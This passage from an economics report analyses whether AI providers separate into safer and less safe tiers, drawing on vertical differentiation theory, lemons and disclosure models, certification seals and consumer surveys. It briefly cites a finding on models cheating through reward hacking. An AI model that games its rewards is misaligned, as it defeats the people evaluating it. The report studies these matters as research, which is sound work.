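With only two providers, any difference in safety produces two tiers. The example explains why providers would differ, but not why a larger number would form two groups.

Shaked and Sutton also considered more than two firms, in a market where the richest buyer has between two and four times the income of the poorest. Only the two best products can sell in this market. If three firms enter, each tries to avoid having the worst product, so all three choose the highest quality and competition drives the price to zero. If entry costs even a little, a third firm expects this and stays out. The market has room for more firms if incomes vary more widely, but Shaked and Sutton could not prove that more than two firms would all choose different qualities.

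Still, the same reasoning suggests that providers would each choose a different level of safety rather than form two crowded groups, because providers at the same level would compete away their profits. Providers in 2026 also look more spread out than split into two groups, though this could have many other causes.

Several providers could profitably share a safe tier if they differed in some other quality. Barigozzi and Ma (2018) extended the theory to two firms that compete on any number of qualities and can set each one separately. Two AI providers might match each other on safety while one writes better software and the other answers faster. Safer and less safe groups can therefore form, but differences in how much buyers care about safety aren't enough to produce them.

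### When safety is mainly a fixed cost

The example leaves out the cost of safety, which can change the result. Much of this cost is fixed, meaning it doesn't depend on how much a provider sells. A study of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon costs the same whether customers send the model a million requests or a trillion. Suppose a full safety programme costs $200 million a year. A provider with 10 billion requests a year pays two cents per request, and one with 100 million requests pays two dollars.

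Fixed costs of this kind tend to leave a market with few firms. Tirole describes a later result by Shaked and Sutton, who considered what would happen if firms priced every quality at the cost of supplying one more unit. If all buyers would then choose the best product, only a limited number of firms can win customers, however large the market. Competition among the best products pushes their prices so low that worse products attract no buyers. This is most likely when firms improve quality mainly through research, because a better product then costs little more to supply than a worse one. Constantatos and Perrakis (1995), in *Différenciation verticale et structure du marché*, reviewed this literature and pointed out that the limit holds even when the fixed cost is close to zero.

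A growing market may not make room for more safe providers. Sutton (2007) explains why in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, using evidence from twenty food and drink markets in six countries. In a larger market, a firm can spread the cost of a better product over more sales, so it pays to spend more on quality, and newcomers must spend more to keep up.

To see the effect with a single seller, suppose it faces buyers like those in the worked example but can raise safety without limit, at a fixed cost equal to the square of the safety level. Its best safety level is 1 with 8 buyers, which costs 1, and 2 with 16 buyers, which costs 4. Doubling the number of buyers therefore quadruples what an entrant must spend to match the seller's safety.

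If safety is mainly a fixed cost and buyers care about it, competition will probably produce a few large, safe providers and only a small, less safe tier. This requires even the buyers who care least about safety to prefer the safest model when it costs no more to supply. It also requires providers to charge close to the cost of supply. A provider that charges much more, perhaps to recover its training costs, leaves room for a cheaper, less safe rival.

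### When safety adds cost or delay to each use

Other safety measures cost money every time a customer uses the model. A provider may run a second model that checks each answer for dangerous content, or pay people to review suspicious requests. Some also take time. If a check adds two seconds to each step, an agent that needs 500 steps will take about 17 minutes longer.

When safety adds a cost to each use, buyers may disagree about which model is better value even if providers sell at cost. Suppose the leader in the worked example now pays 0.3 per use for its safety measures and the rival still pays nothing. If both sell at cost, only buyers with a valuation above 0.7 prefer the safer model, and the rest choose the less safe one. Both tiers can survive any amount of price competition, because providers in one tier can't take the other's customers without selling at a loss. Each tier also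 has room for many providers, although they earn little.

Per-use costs can also eliminate the leader's profit advantage. If the leader pays 0.25 per use, with both safety levels unchanged and each provider charging its most profitable price, the rival gets 46% of buyers and the leader gets 34%. The rival then earns slightly more than the leader, 0.052 against 0.050. Without this cost, the leader earns seven times as much as the rival.

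Even so, per-use costs lead to two groups only if safety comes in large steps, such as having or not having a second model that checks every answer. If providers can adjust safety gradually, each buyer can choose the level beyond which more safety would cost more than it is worth to them. For example, if safety level s costs s²/2 per use and providers sell at cost, a buyer who values each unit of safety at 0.3 wants a level of 0.3, and one who values it at 0.8 wants 0.8. Buyers whose valuations are evenly spread will therefore want evenly spread levels of safety. A regulator who sees two clusters might ask whether some safety measure can only be adopted in full or not at all.

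### When safety makes the model more useful

Sometimes a safer model is a better product. Almost nobody wants an agent that deletes a colleague's file to free up space, or a chatbot that invents a refund policy. Training that prevents these faults benefits even the buyers who care least about safety.

In the theory, if safety also makes a model more useful, every buyer's valuation of safety rises by the same amount, which makes buyers more alike in relative terms. Suppose each unit of safety makes the model worth an extra 1.5 to everyone. Valuations then run from 1.5 to 2.5 instead of from 0 to 1, so the highest is less than twice the lowest. Wauthy's result implies that the less safe provider can't sell anything in this case. A smaller benefit may leave room for both providers. If usefulness adds only 0.5, the highest valuation is three times the lowest, and the less safe provider stays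 in the market by offering a quarter of the leader's safety.

Where the benefit is large, providers face no trade-off, and one that sells a less safe model probably lacks the skill or money to improve it. It might catch up as training methods spread. The UK AI Security Institute found that more capable models weren't more likely to cheat, which fits this hopeful view, at least for reward hacking.

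Refusals are different because buyers disagree about whether a model that refuses more is better. A security researcher who needs working attack code to test a company's defences may find the more cautious model worse at any price. Providers' models may therefore differ in what they refuse because buyers want different products, even if all buyers value safety equally.

### One provider and several downstream firms

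In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled how safety investment is divided between one provider and several competing downstream firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers.

The model has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety training.
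2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training of its own to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and prices follow from the total supply.

Tsoy measures investment by the amount of data used for safety training. A firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the provider's safety data and k is the firm's own. The first term, a, is what a unit would cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost of accidents when there is little safety training. The exponent β sets how quickly more data reduces accidents. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data suits a firm's task less well than the firm's own. If ρ is 0.5, for example, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of a travel agency's.

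Each firm has a target for total safety, the point at which one more example costs as much as it saves. If the provider's data falls short of that target, the firm makes up the difference. With a target of 150, the firm adds 50 if the provider's data is worth 100, and nothing if it is worth 200.

Competition leads firms to set this target above the level that would maximise the industry's combined profit. A travel agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it expands and takes customers from the other agencies. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole. Tsoy's formulas give a rough idea of the size of this effect. With three firms, fairly similar products (0.8 on Tsoy's similarity scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, each firm aims for about 53% more safety than would maximise their joint profit.

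When Tsoy also counts consumers' gains from buying the products, however, the firms' target is too high for the public only if competition is strong. With three firms and a similarity of 0.5, it is too low. These comparisons leave out the harm that accidents do to consumers, which Tsoy adds only in an appendix. More competition can also reduce safety, because each firm earns less and lowers its target as the number of firms grows.

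Tsoy assumes that the provider bears none of the cost of accidents, so it gains from safety only through the fees that firms pay. Bargaining gives it a share of the firms' savings, but it pays the whole cost of its own training. Suppose the provider and the firms have equal bargaining power, the firms pay a flat subscription, and ρ is 0.5. As long as the firms still add safety data of their own, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit. The firms would all benefit from paying it to do more, but each bargains alone and hopes to profit from what the others pay for. When competition between firms is strong, however, the provider can invest more than is best for the industry.

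As long as the firms add their own data, the provider's shortfall wastes money but doesn't make the final products less safe, because every firm still reaches its target. For example, three travel agencies may each pay to teach their chatbots something the provider could have taught the model once. The provider's investment makes the final products safer only when it goes beyond the firms' target, which is more likely with many firms because one round of training benefits them all.

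The provider also invests less if firms pay by the token than if they pay a subscription, because per-token charges raise the cost of every sale and leave less profit to share. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by use, so Tsoy's less favourable case may be the more common one.

The effect of a minimum standard depends on what it covers. A standard for the downstream products changes nothing if it is below the firms' target. If it is above the target, the firms have to do more, and the provider doesn't cut its own investment in response. A standard for the provider's model may lead firms to reduce their own efforts. Suppose again that the target is 150, and a regulator requires the provider to raise its contribution from 100 to 130. Each travel agency then cuts its own contribution from 50 to 20, and its chatbot is as safe as before. The rule may still save money by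 replacing many small training efforts with one large one. To make the chatbots safer, the regulator would have to require more than 150 from the provider. But too strict a standard could make firms give up AI or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy also assumes that regulators enforce the standard perfectly, which none can do in practice.

In Tsoy's model, moving legal liability from the firms to the provider does not affect safety if total liability stays the same, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees.

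Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so it can't show whether providers separate. An appendix sketches a market with several. A firm that can turn to another provider bargains for a lower fee, but investment in safety doesn't change. In the simplest version, though, firms are matched with providers at random, so a provider can't attract customers by being safer. In the theory of vertical differentiation, two tiers form because customers can choose a provider for its quality, which here would be its safety.

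Tsoy's model suggests that final products could differ more in safety than the AI models they are built on. In another appendix, Tsoy lets the firms have different costs. If accidents cost a bank four times as much as they cost a games company, and the two are otherwise alike, the bank's target is twice as high when β is 1. Both could build on the same AI model and sell products of very different safety, and a ranking of AI providers would not show this difference.

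Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only everyday errors, which more training data steadily reduces. Tsoy assumes that extra safety training never makes the AI less useful, so the model applies best to faults that buyers want removed anyway. It probably overstates the market's incentive to add safeguards that slow an AI down or turn customers away.

### Harm to people outside the sale

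Buyers will pay only to avoid the harm they bear themselves, however well they can judge a model's safety. Suppose a safer model prevents $10 of expected harm a month, $2 of it to the buyer and $8 to other people, and costs $5 a month more to supply. Society would gain $5 a month if the buyer chose the safer model. But the buyer will pay at most $2 extra, so a provider would lose money selling it.

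According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace to its source. One of its examples is AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent. The victims usually have no influence over which model someone else uses.

A safe tier only partly protects bystanders, and how much depends on the cause of the harm. The number of accidents depends on how much each model is used. Suppose the safer model causes one accident per million uses and the less safe model causes ten, and twice as many people use the safer one, as in the worked example. The average is then four accidents per million uses, 60% fewer than if everyone used the less safe model, so bystanders benefit from the safe tier even though they didn't choose it.

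Deliberate misuse doesn't fall in the same way, because people who intend harm look for a model that will help them. Someone who wants an intimate image of a classmate can try another provider if the first one refuses. If the less safe model makes equally convincing images, the first provider's refusal may not protect the classmate at all, even if that provider has 90% of the market. The refusal does some good if the less safe model is also less capable, because the attacker then has to use a worse tool. For this kind of harm, the safety of the average provider matters much less than that of the least careful provider whose model is capable enough to cause it.

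## What happens when buyers cannot tell how safe a model is?

A provider can charge more for a safer model only if some buyers recognise that it is safer. Few buyers can tell whether a model is less prone to rare failures or more resistant to attack. Economic theory offers two opposite predictions for products with such hidden qualities. Careful sellers may give up because buyers can't tell them from careless ones, or they may prove their quality and thereby expose the sellers who can't.

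### How hidden quality drives out careful sellers

Akerlof (1970) made the pessimistic case in *The Market for "Lemons"*, using used cars as an example. Owners know whether their car is good or a "lemon", but buyers don't, so both kinds sell at the same price, which reflects the average quality of the cars on sale. Owners of good cars would get less than their cars are worth, so they keep them, and the average quality falls. Buyers then offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw theirs too.

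In Akerlof's numerical example, cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. Each is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times as much to a buyer. At a price of 1, only the owners of cars below 1 want to sell, so the average car on sale has a quality of 0.5. That car is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1 for it. At any other price, too, the average car on sale is worth at most three-quarters of the price to a buyer. No cars are sold, although each would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

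Car owners can't change the quality of the car they are selling, but AI providers choose how safe to make their models, and that choice can make the problem worse. Suppose a carefully made model is worth $10 a month to a business and costs $8 to supply, while a careless one is worth $4 and costs $2. If half the providers are careful and businesses can't tell which, they will pay no more than the average value of $7, so careful providers lose at least $1 a month on each customer. If nine in ten are careful, the price can rise to $9.40 and both kinds of provider make money. But a careful provider then earns $1.40 a month per customer and could earn $7.40 by dropping its safety work, since no customer would notice. Unless something else holds them back, all providers end up supplying careless models.

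According to Akerlof, the problem arises because one seller's good quality raises what buyers expect of all sellers, so most of the benefit goes to its competitors. For example, a provider whose model never invents a court case makes law firms a little more willing to trust AI in general, including its rivals' models.

The AI market of 2026 hasn't collapsed in this way. Anthropic and OpenAI have the highest scores on the Safety Index and, by Menlo Ventures' estimate, together receive most of what businesses pay to connect their software to a model. Businesses may be choosing them for performance rather than safety. But a provider that attracts customers by its performance can fund safety work that those customers can't see, a possibility the simple version of Akerlof's argument leaves out.

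### Why silence should count as bad news

The optimistic prediction comes from Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published a version in 1981. If sellers can prove their quality at no cost, the best seller does so to stand out. The second-best would then look worse if it stayed silent, so it discloses too, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this unraveling. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the argument and the research that followed.

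Suppose four providers have safety levels of 90, 70, 50 and 30, and buyers know these levels but not which provider has which. If nobody discloses, buyers assume each provider is at the average, 60. The provider at 90 can raise buyers' estimate of it by 30 points by publishing its results. The remaining three now average 50, so the provider at 70 gains 20 points by publishing. The last two average 40, so the provider at 50 publishes as well. Only the provider at 30 has no reason to publish, and buyers can infer its level because the other three have disclosed theirs.

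Providers could then expect buyers to reward safety, tiers could form as they do when buyers can see how safe each model is, and governments would not need to require disclosure. Real markets often don't work this way. Restaurants, for example, have usually kept their hygiene reports private until a law required disclosure.

### Why AI providers can stay silent

Unraveling depends on several assumptions, and most of them hold less well for AI. One is that disclosure is free. A provider can write a reassuring summary cheaply, but evidence that buyers can trust may require specialists, weeks of testing and access for outsiders. Suppose credible disclosure costs as much as a provider would gain from 15 extra points. The providers at 90 and 70 still publish, because they gain 30 and 20 points. The provider at 50 would gain only 10, so it stays silent, and buyers assume that the last two providers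 each score 40.

Buyers in this example see two providers that share safety information and two that don't, although the four are evenly spaced in safety. The same process could explain why three companies score far above the other six on information sharing in the Safety Index. A gap in transparency is therefore poor evidence of an equally wide gap in safety.

Providers may not know how safe their own models are, either. If some have never tested for biological risks, a provider that ran a test and got a bad result can hide it by publishing nothing, because buyers can't tell whether it got a bad result or never ran the test. Requiring providers to publish all their results could reduce testing. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that studies side effects less because it would have to disclose what it found.

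Safety also has many dimensions, which lets providers choose what to show. If a model takes ten safety tests and its scores fall at random between 0 and 100, the best score will average about 91, and the provider can publish only that one. Buyers who knew about the other nine tests could assume those scores were worse, but AI has no agreed list of tests that every provider must report. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) notes that providers can promote favourable benchmarks and say little about safety risks or the situations in which a model does badly. In Gray Swan's results, the ranking of providers changes from one test to the next, which gives them room to choose tests that favour them.

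Even complete disclosure works only if buyers notice it, understand it and draw the right conclusion when it is missing. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), some participants had private information and could reveal it to others or withhold it. They revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted the receivers' reactions well and based how much they withheld on those predictions. A business that buys one AI model every year or two gets little such feedback.

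Competition can also discourage disclosure. Hotz and Xiao (2006) showed that firms, including high-quality ones, may keep their quality secret even when disclosure is free. When products differ in several ways, better information can make customers more willing to switch, which forces prices down. A company with loyal customers may therefore prefer not to publish information that would help them compare products.

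Some information could harm a whole industry. Dranove and Jin note that cigarette makers all avoided discussing long-term harm, even though some cigarettes may have been less harmful than others. An AI provider with the lowest rate of dangerous answers might hesitate to advertise it for the same reason. It might also hesitate because customers who see one good result will expect the same from every later model, and providers now release new models every few months.

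Finally, unraveling requires buyers to want the quality in question. A marketing agency has little reason to care whether its chatbot could help someone make a pathogen, so it won't avoid a provider that says nothing about that risk. Buyers may treat silence about invented answers or deleted files as a bad sign, because those failures hurt them, but a provider can still stay silent about dangers to other people without losing sales.

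### Certificates that only some users understand

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, preprint, March 2026) models a market in which certificates are always truthful but many users can't understand them. Two firms each choose between a basic technology and a safer one. "Safer" here means the AI model makes fewer errors for its users, so the results don't cover harm to anyone else.

The safer technology has a fixed cost, F, and costs an extra c per user to run. It saves each user v by preventing errors, but it is slower, which lowers its value to every user by ℓ. Only a share of users, λ₀, recognise the safety benefit at first. A safe firm can buy an amount x of certification for kx²/2, which raises this share by ρx. Users also have preferences unrelated to safety, such as for a familiar interface, and t measures their strength. If t is high, a firm can raise its price without losing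 many users.

The firms choose their technology first, then a safe firm chooses how much certification to buy, and finally both set prices. If only one firm is safe, users on average see its model as better by

Δ = (λ₀ + ρx)v − ℓ

and the firms' most profitable prices are t + (Δ + 2c)/3 for the safe firm and t + (c − Δ)/3 for the other. Before the safe firm pays for certification and for F, the two firms' profits are

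- safe firm: (3t + Δ − c)²/18t
- other firm: (3t − Δ + c)²/18t

The safe firm buys certification until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at x = ρv(3t − c − ℓ + λ₀v)/(9tk − ρ²v²).

If both firms choose the same technology, they share the users equally and earn t/2 each, minus F if both are safe. Two safe firms buy no certification, because it wouldn't win either of them any users. Both firms in a market could therefore be safe and still disclose very little.

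Two thresholds now determine what can happen. The first, F_H, is the most a firm would pay to become the only safe one, which is its profit in that position, before F, minus t/2. The second, F_L, is the most it would pay to match a rival that is already safe, which is t/2 minus its profit as the only unsafe firm. Three outcomes follow:

- Both firms can stay with the basic technology if F is at least F_H.
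- Both firms can be safe if F is at most F_L.
- The firms can separate if F lies between F_L and F_H, which requires F_L to be the lower of the two.

The table compares a market where 80% of users initially understand certification with one where 30% do. In both, t = 1, k = 1, c = 0.2, ℓ = 0.1, v = 1 and ρ = 0.5. These values are only illustrative.

| If one firm is safe and the other isn't | 80% understand at the outset | 30% understand at the outset |
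|---|---|---|
| Share who understand after certification | 90% | 39% |
| Safe firm's price | 1.40 | 1.23 |
| Other firm's price | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Safe firm's share of users | 60% | 51% |
| Safe firm's profit before F | 0.70 | 0.514 |
| Other firm's profit | 0.32 | 0.472 |
| F_H, the most a firm pays to be the only safe one | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| F_L, the most a firm pays to match a safe rival | 0.18 | 0.028 |

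In the first market, both firms adopt the safer technology if its cost, F, is below 0.18, only one does if F is between 0.18 and 0.20, and neither does if F is higher. Two identical firms each earn 0.5 before paying F, so the firms separate only if the safer technology costs between 36% and 40% of that profit.

In the second market, the firms never separate. Both are safe if F is below 0.014, and neither is if F is above 0.028. Between these values, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Becoming the only safe firm would bring in just 0.014, which is less than F, so both stay unsafe if each expects the other to be unsafe. If each expects the other to be safe, both stay safe, because a firm that became unsafe would lose 0.028 and save only F.

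### Why the firms separate so rarely

The firms separate only if the cost of safety is low enough that one firm will pay it to be the only safe one, but high enough that the other won't pay it to catch up. In the first market, the most each firm would pay is almost the same, because the safe firm gains about as much as its rival loses. Two identical firms would each earn 1 per user from half the users. If one becomes safe, it earns 1.2 per user from 60% of them, so its profit rises by 0.22. Its rival earns 0.8 per user from the other 40%, so its profit falls by 0.18. Certification costs the safe firm 0.02, which leaves a gain of 0.20.

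The equations give the band a width of (Δ − c)²/9t − kx²/2. The first term is how much the safe firm's gain exceeds its rival's loss, and the second is the cost of certification. When only 30% of users understand at the start, the first term is less than 0.001 and certification costs 0.015, so the band disappears.

The band is also narrow because of what the model assumes about users. In Shaked and Sutton's theory, a firm that matches its rival's quality starts a price war and loses all its profit. In this model, users' attachment to one product protects both firms, so a firm has less reason to be different. The model also assumes that every user benefits equally from safety, which leaves out differences like those between banks and hobbyists. If users are only half as attached to a product (t = 0.5), the band in the first market widens to between 0.16 and 0.22. The calculation therefore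 shows that a two-tier market can depend on how many buyers understand the evidence as well as on what safety costs, but not that separation must be rare among real providers.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a "quality trap", in which both firms stay with the basic technology although users and firms together would be better off if one were safe. In the market where 30% of users understand, one safe firm would be worth having at any F up to about 0.35, but both firms are certain to stay with the basic technology if F is above 0.028. Users' limited understanding, which Zhang and colleagues give as the cause, is only part of the reason. If all users understood and the other numbers stayed the same, one safe firm would be worth having at any F up to 0.42, but a firm would pay at most 0.26 to be the only safe one because competition leaves some of the benefit with users.

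### What liability changes in the model

In the model, liability makes firms pay for some of the harm their errors cause. This reduces the extra cost of the safer technology, because a safe firm has fewer errors to pay for. Liability raises both thresholds, so the firms are less likely to pool at the low level and more likely to pool at the high one. Liability has this effect even if no user understands a certificate.

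Suppose liability saves a safe firm 0.1 per user. In the market where 30% understand, both firms can now stay with the basic technology only if F is at least 0.049, up from 0.014, and are certain to only if F is above 0.061, up from 0.028. In the market where 80% understand, the range of F in which the firms separate moves from 0.18–0.20 to 0.21–0.24. Liability therefore ends the separation at an F of 0.19, where both firms are now safe, but creates one at 0.22, where both used the basic technology before and one now becomes safe.

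Zhang and colleagues conclude that liability may widen or narrow the band. Their formulas imply, however, that liability narrows it only when no firm would pay anything to be the only safe one, and in that case there is no division. They also warn that heavy liability could keep new firms out or make models refuse too many requests, and that a harm can be hard to trace to one provider.

The model leaves out some ways buyers cope when they can't judge safety. Its users can't infer that an uncertified firm probably has something to hide, and those who don't understand a certificate ignore it. Real buyers may trust a certificate they don't understand because a familiar organisation issued it. That would increase the reward for safe firms, but it would also reward unsafe firms that managed to get certified.

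### How people choose among AI systems of unknown quality

Erlei and colleagues tested how buyers behave in such a market. They recruited 330 people online. Each participant made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or leave it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones ("lemons") 15%. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

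Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group. Six groups had 50 members each. Some of these groups saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy label. The label helped but could mislead, because a third of the lemons also had a high rating. The other 30 participants faced nine lemons but also saw a rating of each system's training data, which was enough to identify the one good system.

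The value of a label depends on how many lemons there are. The last column of the table shows how many more correct answers participants gave, on average, when they had labels.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a randomly chosen system is right | Chance that a system with a high rating is right | Extra correct answers per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
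| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 |

The last of these gains is small enough to be due to chance. With nine lemons, three of the four highly rated systems are bad, so even a participant who used the labels perfectly would have done better to ignore the AI systems. Labels helped people who used AI avoid the worst systems, but didn't change how often people used it.

Participants who saw only names found out after every decision whether the answer was right, yet their estimates of the number of lemons barely improved. They overestimated the number when there were three lemons and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Buyers of real AI models often get no such feedback, so they may learn even less.

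Participants with full information could identify the good system, and they gave about three more correct answers in ten than those who saw only names. The effect could have been larger, but they used AI for only 58% of their decisions, even though the good system was far more accurate than most people. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI. If business customers behave similarly, a provider that proves its quality will win fewer of them than the theory predicts.

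The experiment shows much less about sellers, because it had no real ones. The researchers decided how many systems were bad, and participants could use one without paying, though they gave up the chance to answer for themselves. The researchers fixed these conditions to isolate how people respond to information. But in Akerlof's argument, good sellers leave because prices fall, and in the theory of unraveling, they disclose their quality because buyers will then pay more. Neither can happen when prices are fixed and sellers are simulated. The experiment therefore can't show whether labels would make providers improve their models, drive some of them out or divide the market into tiers. The systems also differed only in accuracy, and Erlei and colleagues expect safety to be harder to communicate.

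### What an AI certificate covers

The best-known certificate for AI companies is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To meet it, a company must assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks and effects on people, check its own work and correct problems. An independent certification body then confirms that the company has these processes and follows them.

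The standard sets no limit on how often a model may give dangerous answers. Two certified providers could follow equally orderly procedures yet sell models that differ greatly in safety, because one accepts risks that the other doesn't. Unlike a test of a single model, the certificate can stay relevant when the provider replaces the model. It is most informative about whether somebody in the company is responsible for finding and dealing with risks.

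Online marketplaces have faced the same choice between certifying procedures and certifying results. Hui, Jin and Liu, in *Designing Quality Certificates*, studied eBay's badge for top sellers. In 2016, eBay removed most customer reports from its criteria and added direct measures of what sellers do, such as shipping quickly. Results matter more to buyers, but they depend partly on luck, which can discourage sellers from trying. An AI provider might similarly do badly on a test because a new method of attack appeared the week before. But if a certificate ignored results, a hospital could learn little from it about whether the model it is buying can resist such an attack.

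Outside evaluations, such as those by the UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, measure results directly. An audit checks a company's claims against its records and could show whether it ran the tests it describes and acted on the results. The Safety Index reviewers found that truly independent checks of this kind are still rare.

Whoever checks a provider needs a reason to be strict. Dranove and Jin describe how bond issuers choose and pay their rating agencies, which gives the agencies a motive to be generous. Garages that test car emissions may pass a failing car because a reputation for leniency attracts customers. AI evaluators who depend on providers for fees, or for early access to models, could face similar pressure to be lenient.

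Competition among certifiers doesn't necessarily help, because sellers can shop around. Suppose three honest evaluators give the same model 50, 60 and 70 out of 100. If the provider can choose which result to publish, buyers see only the 70. A certifier's concern for its reputation may not keep it honest either, since buyers can take years to tell an honest mistake from a favour. Some local authorities in the US check emissions inspectors by sending them cars anonymously. A regulator could similarly test AI evaluators by giving them a model with known faults.

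Evaluators could instead sell their findings to buyers and take no money from providers. But Dranove and Jin point out that this is hard to make profitable, because people who haven't paid can copy those who have, as when diners join the queue outside a well-reviewed restaurant. Public funding avoids this problem, which is an advantage of bodies like the UK institute.

### Why untrustworthy websites sought trust seals

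A badly designed certification can attract less trustworthy companies. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined the privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. The best-known certifier, TRUSTe, relied largely on websites' self-reports and charged them up to $7,999 a year.

Edelman compared the seals with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software gave every website a different email address and counted the messages that came back. It also installed the programs that websites offered and searched them for spyware. Among roughly half a million popular websites, 5.4% (50 of 924) of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without one. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for the websites' popularity and type, and when he considered only websites with sign-up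 forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

A seal is evidence that a company is trustworthy only if trustworthy companies are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal was more common among untrustworthy websites, 0.38% of which had it, than among trustworthy ones, 0.17% of which did. Although about 95% of the websites with the seal were trustworthy, a visitor was wrong to trust a website more because of it.

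The seal also became less reliable over time. Edelman found that none of the 28 members in January 1998 later proved untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006 did. Reputable companies had founded the programme and given it a good name, which less reputable ones could then use. TRUSTe did little to stop them. In ten years it had revoked only two certificates, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 had led it to require any member to make a change.

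A stricter competitor, BBBOnLine, did better. Only 3 of the 287 websites with its seal (about 1%) were untrustworthy, though with so few websites the difference from the average could be due to chance. Its more detailed checks of applicants were slow and created a backlog, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed Edelman's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to change something first. Even if this is true, the seal may not be informative, because websites that improve may still be worse than those that never apply. A fairer objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. A website could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman, who disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argued that visitors took the seal as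 a sign of good conduct in general. An AI buyer could likewise misread a certificate for good management as a sign of a safe model.

### When a seal separates providers

An AI safety seal separates careful providers from careless ones if only the careful ones find it worth getting. Suppose the seal would bring a provider $10 million a year in extra profit. A careful provider already does most of the work required and can qualify for $2 million. A careless one would have to spend $15 million on tests and repairs. Only the careful provider applies, so buyers can rely on the seal. If the certifier asks only for documents that either provider can write for $2 million, both apply and buyers can't use the seal to tell them apart. If qualifying costs everyone at least $12 million, nobody applies.

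TRUSTe's seal was probably cheap for every website, and worth most to those that visitors would otherwise have distrusted. Similarly, a famous AI provider may gain little from a seal because customers already trust it, while an unknown provider with something to hide may gain a lot. A strict certifier can prevent this, but it earns nothing from applicants it rejects. Edelman suggested making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes. But TRUSTe had told visitors in its terms not to rely on its seal, and BBBOnLine, the other website certifier, had disclaimed liability in its own.

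Even a reliable seal gives buyers little detail, because most seals show only whether a company has passed. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim found that certification can split one market into a certified and an uncertified part, and that this may leave people worse off if certification is costly or makes mistakes. The split can also mislead buyers about the providers. Suppose six providers have safety levels of 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and the seal requires 65. Buyers see three certified providers and three uncertified ones, although the safety levels are evenly spaced.

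Providers may then move towards the pass mark. The one at 60 has good reason to improve to 65, while the one at 90 gets no credit for the 25 points above the pass mark and may cut its safety spending to save money. If enough providers respond this way, the seal creates a real gap below 65 and a cluster of providers just above it. Graded results would still reward providers for scoring higher, but only among buyers who understand the grades.

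## Do buyers choose or pay for safer providers?

A safety grade or seal rewards a careful provider only if customers act on it. Surveys and choice experiments record what people say they want. They let researchers vary one feature at a time, but participants rarely spend their own money. Downloads, subscriptions and contracts show what buyers did, but there are usually several possible reasons for their choices.

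### Which assistants consumers use and trust

In June 2026, Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants and weighted the answers to match the age and education of AI users (*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, 2026). In the table, a person's main assistant is the one they use for most of their tasks. The last column adds each provider's overall score on the 2026 AI Safety Index.

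| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant | Users on a paid plan | Provider's safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 85.7% | 58.2% | 32% | 2.28 |
| Gemini (Google) | 77.4% | 25.4% | 18% | 2.01 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 34.1% | 7.0% | 34% | 2.66 |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 35.0% | 4.1% | 28% | Not graded |
| Grok (xAI) | 19.9% | 1.8% | 21% | 0.65 |
| Meta AI (Meta) | 20.5% | 0.6% | Not reported | 1.32 |
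| DeepSeek | 9.7% | 0.6% | 20% | 0.47 |
| Perplexity | 10.1% | 0.5% | 31% | Not graded |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the best safety scores, and 91% of users have a main assistant made by one of them. But Anthropic, which scores highest, has by far the smallest share of the three. OpenAI and Google also have the best-known products, so their lead is weak evidence that users choose providers for safety.

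A poor safety record doesn't prevent growth either. Fortune (2026) reported that Grok's share of the chatbot app market rose from 1.6% to 15.2% in a year, although xAI is near the bottom of the Safety Index. However, hardly any of Zou's respondents made Grok their main assistant, so few people seem to rely on it.

Zou also asked people to rank the assistants they trusted. Claude placed above ChatGPT for 59% of the people who ranked both, and above Gemini for 66% of those who ranked both. Claude was in the top three for 76% of its users, compared with 41% of people who knew about it but didn't use it. This gap of 35 percentage points is the largest for any assistant.

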